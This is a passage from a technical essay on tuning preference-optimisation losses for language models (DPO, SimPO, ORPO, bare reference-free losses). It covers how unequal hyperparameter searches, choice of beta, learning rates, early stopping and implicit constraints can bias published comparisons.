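The one-to-one test of HyPO gave both losses the same hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and beta that a developer fixes before training. Only the loss differed, but the shared values were the usual ones for DPO, and a setting that suits one loss may be poor for another. Such a test shows the effect of changing the loss at one particular setting. To find out which loss is better, an experimenter has to tune the hyperparameters for each loss separately.

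These two questions can have different answers for HyPO. In the example of premature satisfaction, with a beta of 1, DPO's weight had dropped to 0.12 while the policy still preferred the rejected response. With a beta of 0.1, the weight would have dropped only to 0.45. When Liu and colleagues reduced DPO's beta from 0.1 to 0.01 for a Mistral model, the share of validation pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 49.5% to 60.5%. HyPO's clipping raised the same kind of accuracy by 4.5 points without a change of beta, so DPO with a smaller beta might have closed part of the gap. The main comparison in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* is less open to this doubt because each method had its own small hyperparameter search.

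### Beta on different scales

Beta determines how much a pair's margin must grow before the pair gets little weight in the gradient. This weight, $\sigma(-\text{logit})$, falls from 0.50 at a logit of 0 to 0.12 at a logit of 2. For the logit to rise by 2, the margin between the two log-probabilities must grow by $2/\beta$ nats in DPO and the bare reference-free loss, while in SimPO the margin between the average log-probabilities must grow by $2/\beta$ nats per token.

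| Loss | Beta | Where the value comes from | Growth in margin that takes the weight from 0.50 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | Default of Rafailov and colleagues | 20 nats |
| DPO | 0.01 | Best Mistral run of Liu and colleagues | 200 nats |
| SimPO | 2.0 | Low end of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend | 1 nat per token (200 nats for 200-token responses) |
| Bare loss | 100 | Best Mistral run of Liu and colleagues | 0.02 nats |

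Length normalisation accounts for the gap between SimPO's beta and DPO's. But DPO and the bare loss both multiply the log-probabilities of whole responses by beta, so their betas are on the same scale. Their best values still differ by a factor of 10,000.

Any single beta would therefore handicap one of the two losses. Suppose both had a beta of 100. In a DPO run, every pair starts with a logit of zero, and its weight falls below 1% once its margin has grown by 0.05 nats, so the policy would change little from the SFT model. The bare loss would keep giving a large weight to every pair that the policy ranks incorrectly, which is more than half of them at the start.

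With both betas at 0.01, the two losses are almost the same on many pairs. A reference margin of −20 nats changes the starting weight only from 0.50 to 0.55, though a margin of −200, which a large difference in length can produce, changes it to 0.88. The bare loss's score at 0.01 would be informative, because that run would differ from DPO's best run only in lacking the reference margins. But Liu and colleagues report only the bare loss's best beta, not the other values they tried.

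### A stopping rule inside the bare loss

At a beta of 100, the bare loss stops training on a pair very abruptly once its order is right. If the chosen response is ahead by 0.05 nats, which makes it 5% more probable than the rejected one, the logit is 5 and the weight is

$$\sigma(-100 \times 0.05) = \sigma(-5) \approx 0.007.$$

A pair that is wrong by the same 0.05 nats has a weight of 0.993, almost 150 times as much. For a beta this large, the loss is very close to

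$$\beta \max(0, -\Delta_\theta),$$

which is zero for every correctly ranked pair and grows in a straight line with the size of the error for the rest.

A large beta also multiplies the whole gradient, but this scaling alone barely changes the steps in most of these experiments. They use optimisers from the Adam family, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. A large beta instead affects training by changing which pairs determine the direction of the steps.

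This stopping rule may explain why 100 was the best value, but that is an inference from the formula, and no one has measured it in these runs. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that a high beta may prevent degeneration, because beta multiplies the entropy bonus in the maximum-entropy objective behind the bare loss, so a high value favours varied output. Both explanations could be right. If the stopping rule did matter, the choice of beta still limited how far each pair could move the policy in the best run without a reference model.

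### How tuning reversed a published result

Liu and colleagues swept DPO's beta on three models, using the SFT model as the reference each time, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
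| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | Degenerate |

The best beta for DPO is close to values at which the score drops sharply. On Mistral, halving beta from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the score by 3.9 points. On Tulu 2, halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 drops the score below the SFT model's, and halving it again ruins the output. An experimenter who keeps beta well above these values to be safe will underrate DPO. The scores also rise and fall where one would expect a smooth curve, which suggests that single runs carry noise of perhaps a point.

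The sweep shows how much the measured value of a reference model depends on tuning. With its best beta, the bare loss scored 12.84 on Mistral. DPO scored 3.4 points higher than that with a beta of 0.01, 1.2 points higher with the usual 0.1, and half a point lower with 0.005. Tuning the bare loss but leaving DPO at 0.1 would have shown about a third of the difference that Liu and colleagues report.

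Tuning DPO's beta reversed its comparison with ORPO, a reference-free loss. ORPO had scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of the 13.4 scored by Zephyr, a 2023 chat model trained by DPO with a beta of 0.1. Liu and colleagues started from the same SFT model as Zephyr and reached 16.25 by lowering beta. ORPO's lead of 1.3 points became a deficit of 1.5, although neither loss had changed.

This reversal has the same flaw as the result it overturned, because Liu and colleagues tried five betas for DPO but took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard. They showed that the earlier DPO baseline was badly tuned, but not that tuned DPO beats tuned ORPO.

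ORPO's published form has no beta, which amounts to fixing beta at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best learning rate for that form, then added a beta to its preference term and tuned it. This raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points. For ASFT, a related reference-free loss, the gain was 8.3 points on the same model and 43.4 points on a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model. A researcher who compared either loss with DPO without tuning beta could have attributed the lower scores to the missing reference model.

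The effect of replacing one reference model with another also depends on beta. When Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral model with a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the best beta rose from 0.01 to 1.

| Beta | SFT model as reference | Stronger Mistral as reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 3.0 |
| Best for each | 16.25 | 20.25 | 4.0 |

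If the experimenter holds beta fixed, the same stronger reference can thus appear to add anywhere from 1 to almost 6 points, depending on the value chosen. On Tulu 2, that reference gave degenerate output at a beta of 0.1 but scored 7.85 at a beta of 1, so an experimenter who tested only 0.1 would have reported a collapse.

### Learning rates and search ranges

The number of hyperparameters differs between losses too. DPO has a learning rate and a beta, and SimPO also has a target margin (gamma). Trying every combination of three values for each takes 9 runs for DPO and 27 for SimPO, so tuning effort can differ greatly even when the same rule is used for both.

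Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 and a gamma between 0.5 and 1.5 for SimPO. They found tuning crucial for all the offline methods they compared, including DPO. They also say a small learning rate is one reason SimPO keeps what the model already knew.

SimPO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. Runs with SimPO normally use rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and a rate of $10^{-5}$ can make the trained model write incoherent text or repeat itself endlessly. Yet Gorbatovski and colleagues found that $10^{-5}$ was the best of the three rates they tried for ORPO in its original form, where training starts from a base model that has had no SFT. An experimenter who used a learning rate from an ORPO recipe for SimPO might see a collapse and conclude that preference training needs a reference model.

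### The size of the effect for DPO alone

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) map these settings in the most detail in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by SFT and then by DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. They trained every size with the same nine configurations, which combined learning rates of $1$, $2$ and $4\times10^{-6}$ with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and added others for a total of 10 to 18 per size. They evaluated the models on eleven benchmarks, four of which use an AI judge to assess chat responses. Training and evaluation, including extra runs on Llama models and a second dataset, took almost 12,000 GPU-hours.

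At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations differ by about 295 Elo points, which means the best should win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improves on the SFT model by 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. A poor choice of settings can therefore lose more than DPO training gains, and the worst configurations scored below the SFT model.

SimPO's published lead over DPO on Mistral-Base, 21.5% to 15.1% against the same opponent, corresponds to about 75 Elo points, a quarter of the spread between DPO's own settings at 4 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and opponents all differ, but it suggests that tuning could easily create or hide a gap of that size.

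Settings copied from an earlier experiment can perform badly on a different model. Mahadik and colleagues took the best of the nine shared configurations for one model and measured its regret on another, on a scale where 0 is the best of the nine and 1 the worst. The regret was 0 from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, but 0.997 from 1.7 to 4 billion, where the smaller model's best configuration was nearly the worst for the larger. Similarity in size did not reliably predict how well settings transferred, since the 0.6-billion model's best configuration had a regret of only 0.287 on the 8-billion model. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine configurations were broadly similar within the two smallest models and within the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative.

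The settings transferred no better between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine configurations with UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the best learning rate and beta on each dataset, judged by all eleven benchmarks together, and the regret from reusing the original settings on UltraFeedback.

| Model size (billions) | Best on the original data | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret on UltraFeedback |
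|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8 | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14 | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 |

Many of these best values lie at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may be outside it. The amount of training may explain part of the pattern, though this is only a guess from the numbers and doesn't fit the smaller models. One pass through UltraFeedback takes 469 steps, and one through the larger dataset takes 2,031. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, a learning rate four times as high nearly makes up for having about a quarter as many steps.

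Most published comparisons between DPO and reference-free losses also use UltraFeedback. DPO's best beta on this dataset was 0.04 or more for most of the Qwen3 models, 0.01 for Liu and colleagues' Mistral model, 0.02 for Tulu 2, and 0.003 for Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model. These teams used different benchmarks to choose beta, which may account for some of the range. But it isn't safe to take DPO's beta from a paper about another model, even when the data are the same.

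### Choosing the winner by validation loss

How an experimenter picks the best run also matters. Mahadik and colleagues found that the loss on held-out preference pairs was close to useless for choosing DPO settings, although it is the obvious measure because it takes little compute and needs no judge. The configuration with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it was the worst configuration of all. Across the five model sizes, the rank correlation between validation loss and chat quality was 0.18.

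Part of the problem is that beta appears inside the loss, so runs with different betas have losses on different scales. Comparing only runs with the same beta did not solve the problem, because the correlation between loss and overall benchmark performance then ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest.

The problem is worse when comparing different losses. DPO's validation loss measures how much the policy has improved on the reference margins, while the bare loss at a beta of 100 measures little except how badly the policy misranks the pairs it still gets wrong. Liu and colleagues used validation loss to choose the checkpoint for each of their losses, but this rule may have picked a good stopping point for one loss and a bad one for another. Mahadik and colleagues tested the choice between configurations, not between checkpoints of one run, so their result only gives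 reason to suspect a problem here.

Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per configuration, so some of the 295 points may be noise. Their grid shows that an untuned DPO baseline can be wrong by a large amount. But because they kept the DPO loss fixed, it doesn't show whether training without a reference model is more or less sensitive to hyperparameters.

### What remains after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closer to tuning all the losses equally. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT and then with each of eight preference losses, trying at least six betas per loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days. The table shows four of the losses on Llama 3.1 8B. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) keeps the reference model but uses a squared error instead of DPO's logistic loss. ORPO is used here without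 its supervised term and with a tuned beta.

| Loss | Reference model in the loss | Settings tried | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 18 | 19.0 (17.1 to 20.8) |
| IPO | Yes | 18 | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.6) |
| SimPO | No | 7 | 21.5 (19.6 to 23.4) |
| ORPO | No | 24 | 20.9 (18.9 to 22.9) |

The four are close, and their confidence intervals overlap. They are closer still on summarisation with the 3-billion model, with win rates of 91.2% for DPO, 91.4% for IPO, 91.6% for SimPO and 90.2% for ORPO, though a task on which every method scores above 90% can't separate them well. On Mistral 7B, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard and IPO on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other methods perform about as well as DPO or worse. The Arena-Hard figures slightly favour the reference-free losses, which lead by about 2 points. But SimPO and ORPO, unlike DPO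 and IPO, divide by response length, so this lead may have nothing to do with the reference model.

Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise had a larger effect. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. The four pointwise losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard, and three of them use a reference model. So the two reference-free pairwise losses beat three reference-based pointwise ones by at least 3.6 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the split between pairwise and pointwise losses also held when each method's three best configurations were averaged, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run per method.

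The search was not quite equal even here. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave SimPO a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of gamma to beta, because Meng and colleagues had already done part of the search for the same data and model size. SimPO still had the highest Arena-Hard score, but its count of seven runs leaves out that earlier tuning.

In another experiment that seems to favour the reference model, Gorbatovski and colleagues shrank the SFT dataset before applying each loss. With only 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. It is plausible that a reference margin helps most when the starting model is weak. However, this experiment also reused settings, since each loss kept the hyperparameters that had been best with the full SFT data. Settings transfer badly between models, so the experiment needs a new hyperparameter search, which might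 let the reference-free losses catch up.

### The best of many runs

More tuning raises a method's reported score even when the hyperparameters make no difference at all. Suppose two losses are equally good, every setting of each is equally good, and the score of a run varies around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. That is about the size of the standard deviation that Meng and colleagues report for raw win rates. A team that tries $n$ settings and publishes the best one will, on average, report a score above the true value by

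$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

points, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, if the noise is normal and independent between runs.

| Number of runs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best (points) | 0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 1.87 |

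With 20 runs for a new method and 3 for the baseline, the new method wins by about one point through luck alone. The bias grows slowly after the first few runs, so a baseline with a single run is at the greatest disadvantage. In the Llama 3.1 8B comparison above, 18 runs for DPO and 7 for SimPO would give DPO a half-point advantage through luck, but the result favors SimPO.

Some settings really are better than others, which makes unequal search more damaging. Suppose the true quality of the settings varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1 point. The published scores of single runs then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$ points, and the best of 20 beats the best of 3 by 3.2 points on average. About 2.9 of those points reflect a real difference in quality, because the 20-run team has found better settings. But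 the other team could have found equally good settings for its own loss with as many runs.

Retraining the winning configuration with new random seeds, and reporting only the new runs, removes the part due to luck but not the larger part, which comes from the wider search. The part due to luck is smaller than in this calculation because all the runs use the same test prompts, so some of the noise raises or lowers every score together.

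### Ease of tuning as part of the method

Equal tuning can hide differences in how much tuning each loss needs, which matters in practice. A developer who can do only three runs has little use for a loss that needs fifty to reach its best performance. Experiments should measure this separately by comparing results after a small search. Comparing a well-tuned method with a barely tuned one measures neither the best performance of each method nor the tuning required to reach it.

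DPO should be easier to tune than the bare loss because every pair starts a DPO run with a weight of 0.50, whatever the beta. In the bare loss, beta affects how much each pair counts from the first step. The two pairs with margins of −20 and +20 nats, which had weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at a beta of 0.1, would start at 0.55 and 0.45 with a beta of 0.01, and at almost 1 and almost 0 with a beta of 1. A wrong beta in the bare loss therefore changes which pairs the model effectively trains on, as well as the point at which training on a pair fades.

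For SimPO and ORPO, however, the best beta varied less than it did for DPO. Across four combinations of model and dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues found best betas for DPO of 0.05, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.005, a 17-fold range. SimPO's were 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, and ORPO's lay between 0.2 and 0.7, both about a fourfold range. DPO's largest value was for summarisation, where responses are short. This is expected because DPO's loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, so longer responses build up large margins faster and need a smaller beta. Length normalisation removes this dependence on length. If SimPO's settings transfer better, the likely cause is again the normalisation rather than the absence of a reference model, and a length-normalised DPO should share the advantage. But the grids were coarse, and the range of best betas doesn't measure how much a wrong beta hurts performance.

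SimPO's additional hyperparameter may also add less tuning work than it seems to. On Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven values of gamma, and the best configuration set gamma to half of beta, the ratio they had fixed in advance for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who accepts this ratio only has to tune the learning rate and beta, as in DPO.

A reference-free loss needs less memory and computation per run, so one could argue for giving it more tuning runs within the same GPU budget. However, storing the reference margins before training removes most of this difference. Shorter trial runs also reduce the computation needed for a proper search with any loss. In the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of configurations after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size.

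Of the five beta values Liu and colleagues tried for DPO, two came within a point of the best on Mistral and two did on Tulu 2. They don't report how many did for the reference-free loss, so we can't tell from their experiments which loss is easier to tune.

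## Small learning rates and early stopping as a hidden constraint

Learning-rate searches tend to select small values because large ones ruin the output. With a small learning rate and a short run, the policy stays close to its starting point, usually the reference model, whether or not the objective includes a reference-model term. If removing the term under these conditions leaves the score unchanged, the training schedule may simply have made the term redundant.

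### A penalty that has no time to act

A model with one parameter shows how large this effect can be for the explicit KL penalty of RLHF. Let $\theta$ be 0 for the reference model, and let the expected reward rise by $g$ for every unit of $\theta$. Close to the start, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}F\theta^2$, where the curvature $F$ is large if a small change in the parameter changes the policy's output a lot. The penalised objective is then

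$$g\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta F\theta^2,$$

and each training step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta$ by $\eta(g - \beta F\theta)$. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the parameter after $t$ steps is

$$\theta_{\text{free}} = g\eta t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_{\text{pen}} = \frac{g}{\beta F}\left(1 - e^{-\beta F\eta t}\right),$$

without and with the penalty. Both runs take the same first step, because the penalty has no gradient at $\theta = 0$ and starts to pull only once the policy has moved. After that, the free run continues at a constant rate, while the penalised run slows down and settles at $g/(\beta F)$, where the pull of the penalty equals the push of the reward.

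The ratio between their KL divergences depends on a single number, $u = \beta F\eta t$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pen}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{free}}} = \left(\frac{1 - e^{-u}}{u}\right)^2$$

| $u$ | Penalised run's KL, relative to the free run | Penalised run's reward gain, relative to the free run | Penalised run's KL, relative to its own final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 95% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% | 15% |
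| 1 | 40% | 63% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Suppose two teams use the same beta, learning rate and reward, and $\beta F\eta$ is 0.001. Each compares a penalised run with an unpenalised one. The team that stops after 100 steps will find that the penalty hardly matters, since the penalised run has 91% of the unpenalised run's KL. The team that stops after 3,000 steps will find a tenfold difference in KL.

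The learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product, $\eta t$, so halving one has the same effect as halving the other. When the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces $\eta t$. Judging convergence by eye is risky because many schedules reduce the learning rate to zero, which flattens the KL at the end of any run, even one whose penalty never had a noticeable effect.

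An experimenter can check for this problem by measuring each policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If the KL is about the same with and without the penalty, the penalty was nearly inactive, and equal scores are weak evidence about whether training needs it.

### Early stopping as a substitute for a penalty

In the one-parameter model, the two runs pass through exactly the same policies at different speeds. The penalised run converges to the policy that the unpenalised run reaches after $1/(\beta F\eta)$ steps, which is 1,000 steps in the example. A team could therefore get the same policy by dropping the penalty and stopping at step 1,000.

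Statisticians have long known a similar correspondence in linear regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. Gradient descent that starts at zero and stops early also keeps the coefficients small, without a penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods for infinitely small gradient steps. Along a direction in which the data have variance $s$, ridge regression fits a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of what ordinary least squares would fit, and gradient descent stopped at time $t$ fits a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$. If $\lambda = 1/t$, these fractions are 9% and 10% for $ts = 0.1$, and 50% and 63% for $ts = 1$.

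No single $\lambda$ makes the two fractions equal in every direction. But Ali and colleagues prove that, for any stopping time $t$, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$. The factor is at most 1.22 when the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction and each method uses its best setting. Someone who removed the ridge penalty from a regression and stopped training at a good time would therefore lose little accuracy, and might wrongly conclude that the problem needs no regularisation.

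With more than one parameter, a KL penalty and early stopping no longer lead to the same policy. Suppose two parameters each add 1 to the reward per unit, but the KL's curvature is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Without a penalty, both grow at the same rate, and stopping when each reaches 1 gives a KL of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 9) = 5$ nats and a reward gain of 2. A penalised run that settles at 5 nats ends with the parameters at 3 and 1/3 and a reward gain of 3.33. The penalty limits the parameter that raises the KL more, so the policy gains more reward per nat, which is an advantage only if the reward is accurate.

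### A test with a known true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what the penalty does in RLHF. Normally one would need new human judgments at every stage of training to check whether true quality is still rising. They instead replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 synthetic comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then trained policies to raise the proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score during training.

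The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on things such as the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. Larger proxies could take more optimisation before the gold score fell.

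Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a set of runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL, the gold score was the same for every penalty, including zero. Penalised runs moved along the same curve but settled earlier on it, which Gao and colleagues describe as "akin to early stopping".

As in the simple model, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, as $\tfrac{1}{2}F(g\eta t)^2$ does, and levelled off with stronger penalties. Penalised runs also had a higher proxy score than unpenalised runs at the same KL, as in the two-parameter example. But their gold score was no higher, so the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in quality.

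Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default settings for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF). PPO has its own mechanism for slowing changes to the policy, so their setup already contained an implicit constraint.

If it does hold more widely, an RLHF team can replace the penalty with a well-chosen stopping point. Finding that point is harder outside the laboratory, where there is no gold model and the proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked. With a penalty, the run can settle by itself, but choosing beta well requires the same knowledge of true quality. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish without a penalty in 2019, but that was at the end of training, and earlier checkpoints may still have been good.

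### Where the model fails for DPO

In the one-parameter model, the penalty eventually stops the policy. The reference margin in DPO does not. For a single pair, the weight $\sigma(-\text{logit})$ shrinks as the logit grows, but it never becomes negative, so training never pulls the policy back. If $c$ is the squared length of the gradient of the policy margin, and we treat it as constant, the logit $z$ follows

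$$z + e^z = 1 + \beta^2 c\,\eta t.$$

When $\beta^2 c\,\eta t$ is 10, the logit is 2.2. Ten times as many steps raise it to 4.6, and another ten times as many to 6.9. With a beta of 0.1, the policy margin has then grown by 69 nats and is still growing. The movement becomes very slow, but there is no point at which the policy settles. (Contradictory labels can create such a point, because they push the same margin in both directions.)

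The other difference is at the start of training. A KL penalty has no effect on the first step, but the reference margin affects the weights immediately. DPO starts with equal weights on all pairs, while the bare reference-free loss does not. A short schedule can prevent either policy from collapsing by keeping both near the start, but it can't make the two losses equivalent, because they still weight the pairs differently. The two runs become nearly identical only when beta times the reference margin is close to zero for most pairs.

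The policy can also change in ways that do not affect the DPO loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%.

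Which of these policies a run reaches depends on its starting point and path. The SFT initialisation, learning rate and number of steps therefore constrain the policy in DPO, even though the loss includes the reference model. To test whether training drifts towards unrated responses, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on one preference pair to choose paths through a tree. DPO and two related losses all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the pair, although DPO's results were noisy across repeated runs.

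### Over-optimisation with the reference model in place

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for over-optimisation in real language models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They tried three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss) and seven values of beta. Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

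As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with a low beta did best within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the KL kept growing. With a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. These runs therefore peaked after at most about 30 steps at the full learning rate. The evaluation covered only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later.

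The KL value at which quality peaks depends on the model and the loss, and Rafailov and colleagues show the peaks in plots without giving a general figure. At the same betas, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and its quality began to decline almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this formula.

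All of these runs kept the reference model in the loss, but those with low betas still over-optimised, so stopping at the right time matters for DPO too. If an experimenter compares only final checkpoints, the model trained with one loss may be near its peak and the other well past it, and the gap between them may come from the length of the run. This can favour either loss. The experiment had no reference-free runs, so it can't show whether removing the reference margin makes the peak come earlier or the decline steeper.

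### SimPO's explanation of its low KL

Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL of their SimPO policies to three factors outside the loss: "a small learning rate", preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and the "intrinsic robustness" of language models, which can learn from new data without losing prior knowledge. If they are right, these factors implicitly constrain the policy in place of the reference term, and SimPO's success shows that the term is redundant when SimPO is trained in the usual way.

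The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require changing the learning rate or the variety of the data, and Meng and colleagues' KL experiment varied beta instead. They found that a higher beta reduced the KL on held-out chosen responses for both SimPO and DPO. The theory predicts this for DPO. In SimPO, beta doesn't multiply a distance from a reference model, so a higher beta probably reduces the KL by making the weight of a correctly ranked pair shrink sooner. The shrinking weight of the logistic loss would then be an implicit constraint as well.

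At high betas, the KL fell more sharply for DPO than for SimPO, so the reference term does seem to keep the policy closer to the reference model when beta is large enough. In the Mistral-Base setting, however, lower betas gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the higher KL. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. They report no collapse "with proper tuning", but say that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. Proper tuning includes choosing a small learning rate, so the lack of collapse doesn't show how SimPO behaves without that constraint.

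### Validation loss as a stopping rule

Liu and colleagues followed the Zephyr recipe and trained each policy for about 6,000 steps. The Zephyr paper evaluated the final checkpoint and reported overfitting, but found that it did no harm. Liu and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by validation loss.

Early stopping on validation loss makes the length of training depend on the loss under test. If the loss without a reference model reaches its lowest validation value after 1,000 steps and DPO after 4,000, the experiment compares a short run without the reference model to a long run with it. Where validation loss rises as the policy starts to drift, early stopping also discards the later checkpoints in which the damage would appear, so training without a reference model looks more stable than it would on a fixed schedule. But early stopping can also end a run too soon and understate its best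 score.

The effect was probably small for DPO with a beta of 0.1. On AlpacaEval 2, Liu and colleagues' selected checkpoints scored 0.6 points above the released Zephyr model and 0.2 above the released Tulu 2 model trained by DPO. These gaps are within the noise expected from single runs. No such comparison exists for the bare loss or for low betas, where the policy can drift further and the stopping point should matter more.

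Validation loss is also a poor guide to quality within a run. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy at ranking pairs correlated much with the checkpoints' win rates. It is safer to save checkpoints at the same steps for every loss function, evaluate them all and publish the whole curve.

### Other implicit constraints

Several other common parts of a training setup limit how far the policy moves, and most papers mention them only in a list of settings. They differ in what they keep the policy close to.

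| Constraint | How it works | What it keeps the policy close to |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | Allows only certain changes to the weights | The starting weights |
| Gradient clipping | Shortens unusually large gradients | The weights before the current step |
| PPO clipping | Stops rewarding large changes in a token's probability | The policy that wrote the current batch |
| Supervised term | Keeps raising the probability of chosen responses | The chosen responses in the data |
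| On-policy sampling | Trains on responses the policy already gives | The current policy |

A low-rank adapter freezes the original weights and trains an addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The addition starts at zero, so the policy begins exactly at the reference model. The adapter restricts the kind of change more than its size, because the policy can move only in the directions the adapter permits but can still move far in them.

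Gradient clipping scales down any gradient longer than a set maximum. In plain gradient descent, this limits the total distance the weights can move to the number of steps times the learning rate times that maximum. With Adam-type optimisers, which already rescale their steps, clipping mainly limits the damage from occasional extreme batches. A reference-free loss that produces a few very large gradients could depend on clipping for stability, and an ablation that changes only the loss would not reveal this.

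PPO compares the probability of each token under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio moves beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favours, the objective gives no incentive to move it further. This slows the policy's change, but the policy can still move far over many batches because each batch starts from the new policy. Ten successive increases of 20% multiply a token's probability by about six. Gao and colleagues note that this mechanism makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they do not know why.

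The supervised term in losses such as CPO and ORPO keeps the policy near its starting point if the SFT model generated the chosen responses, but it can pull the policy away if a different model generated them.

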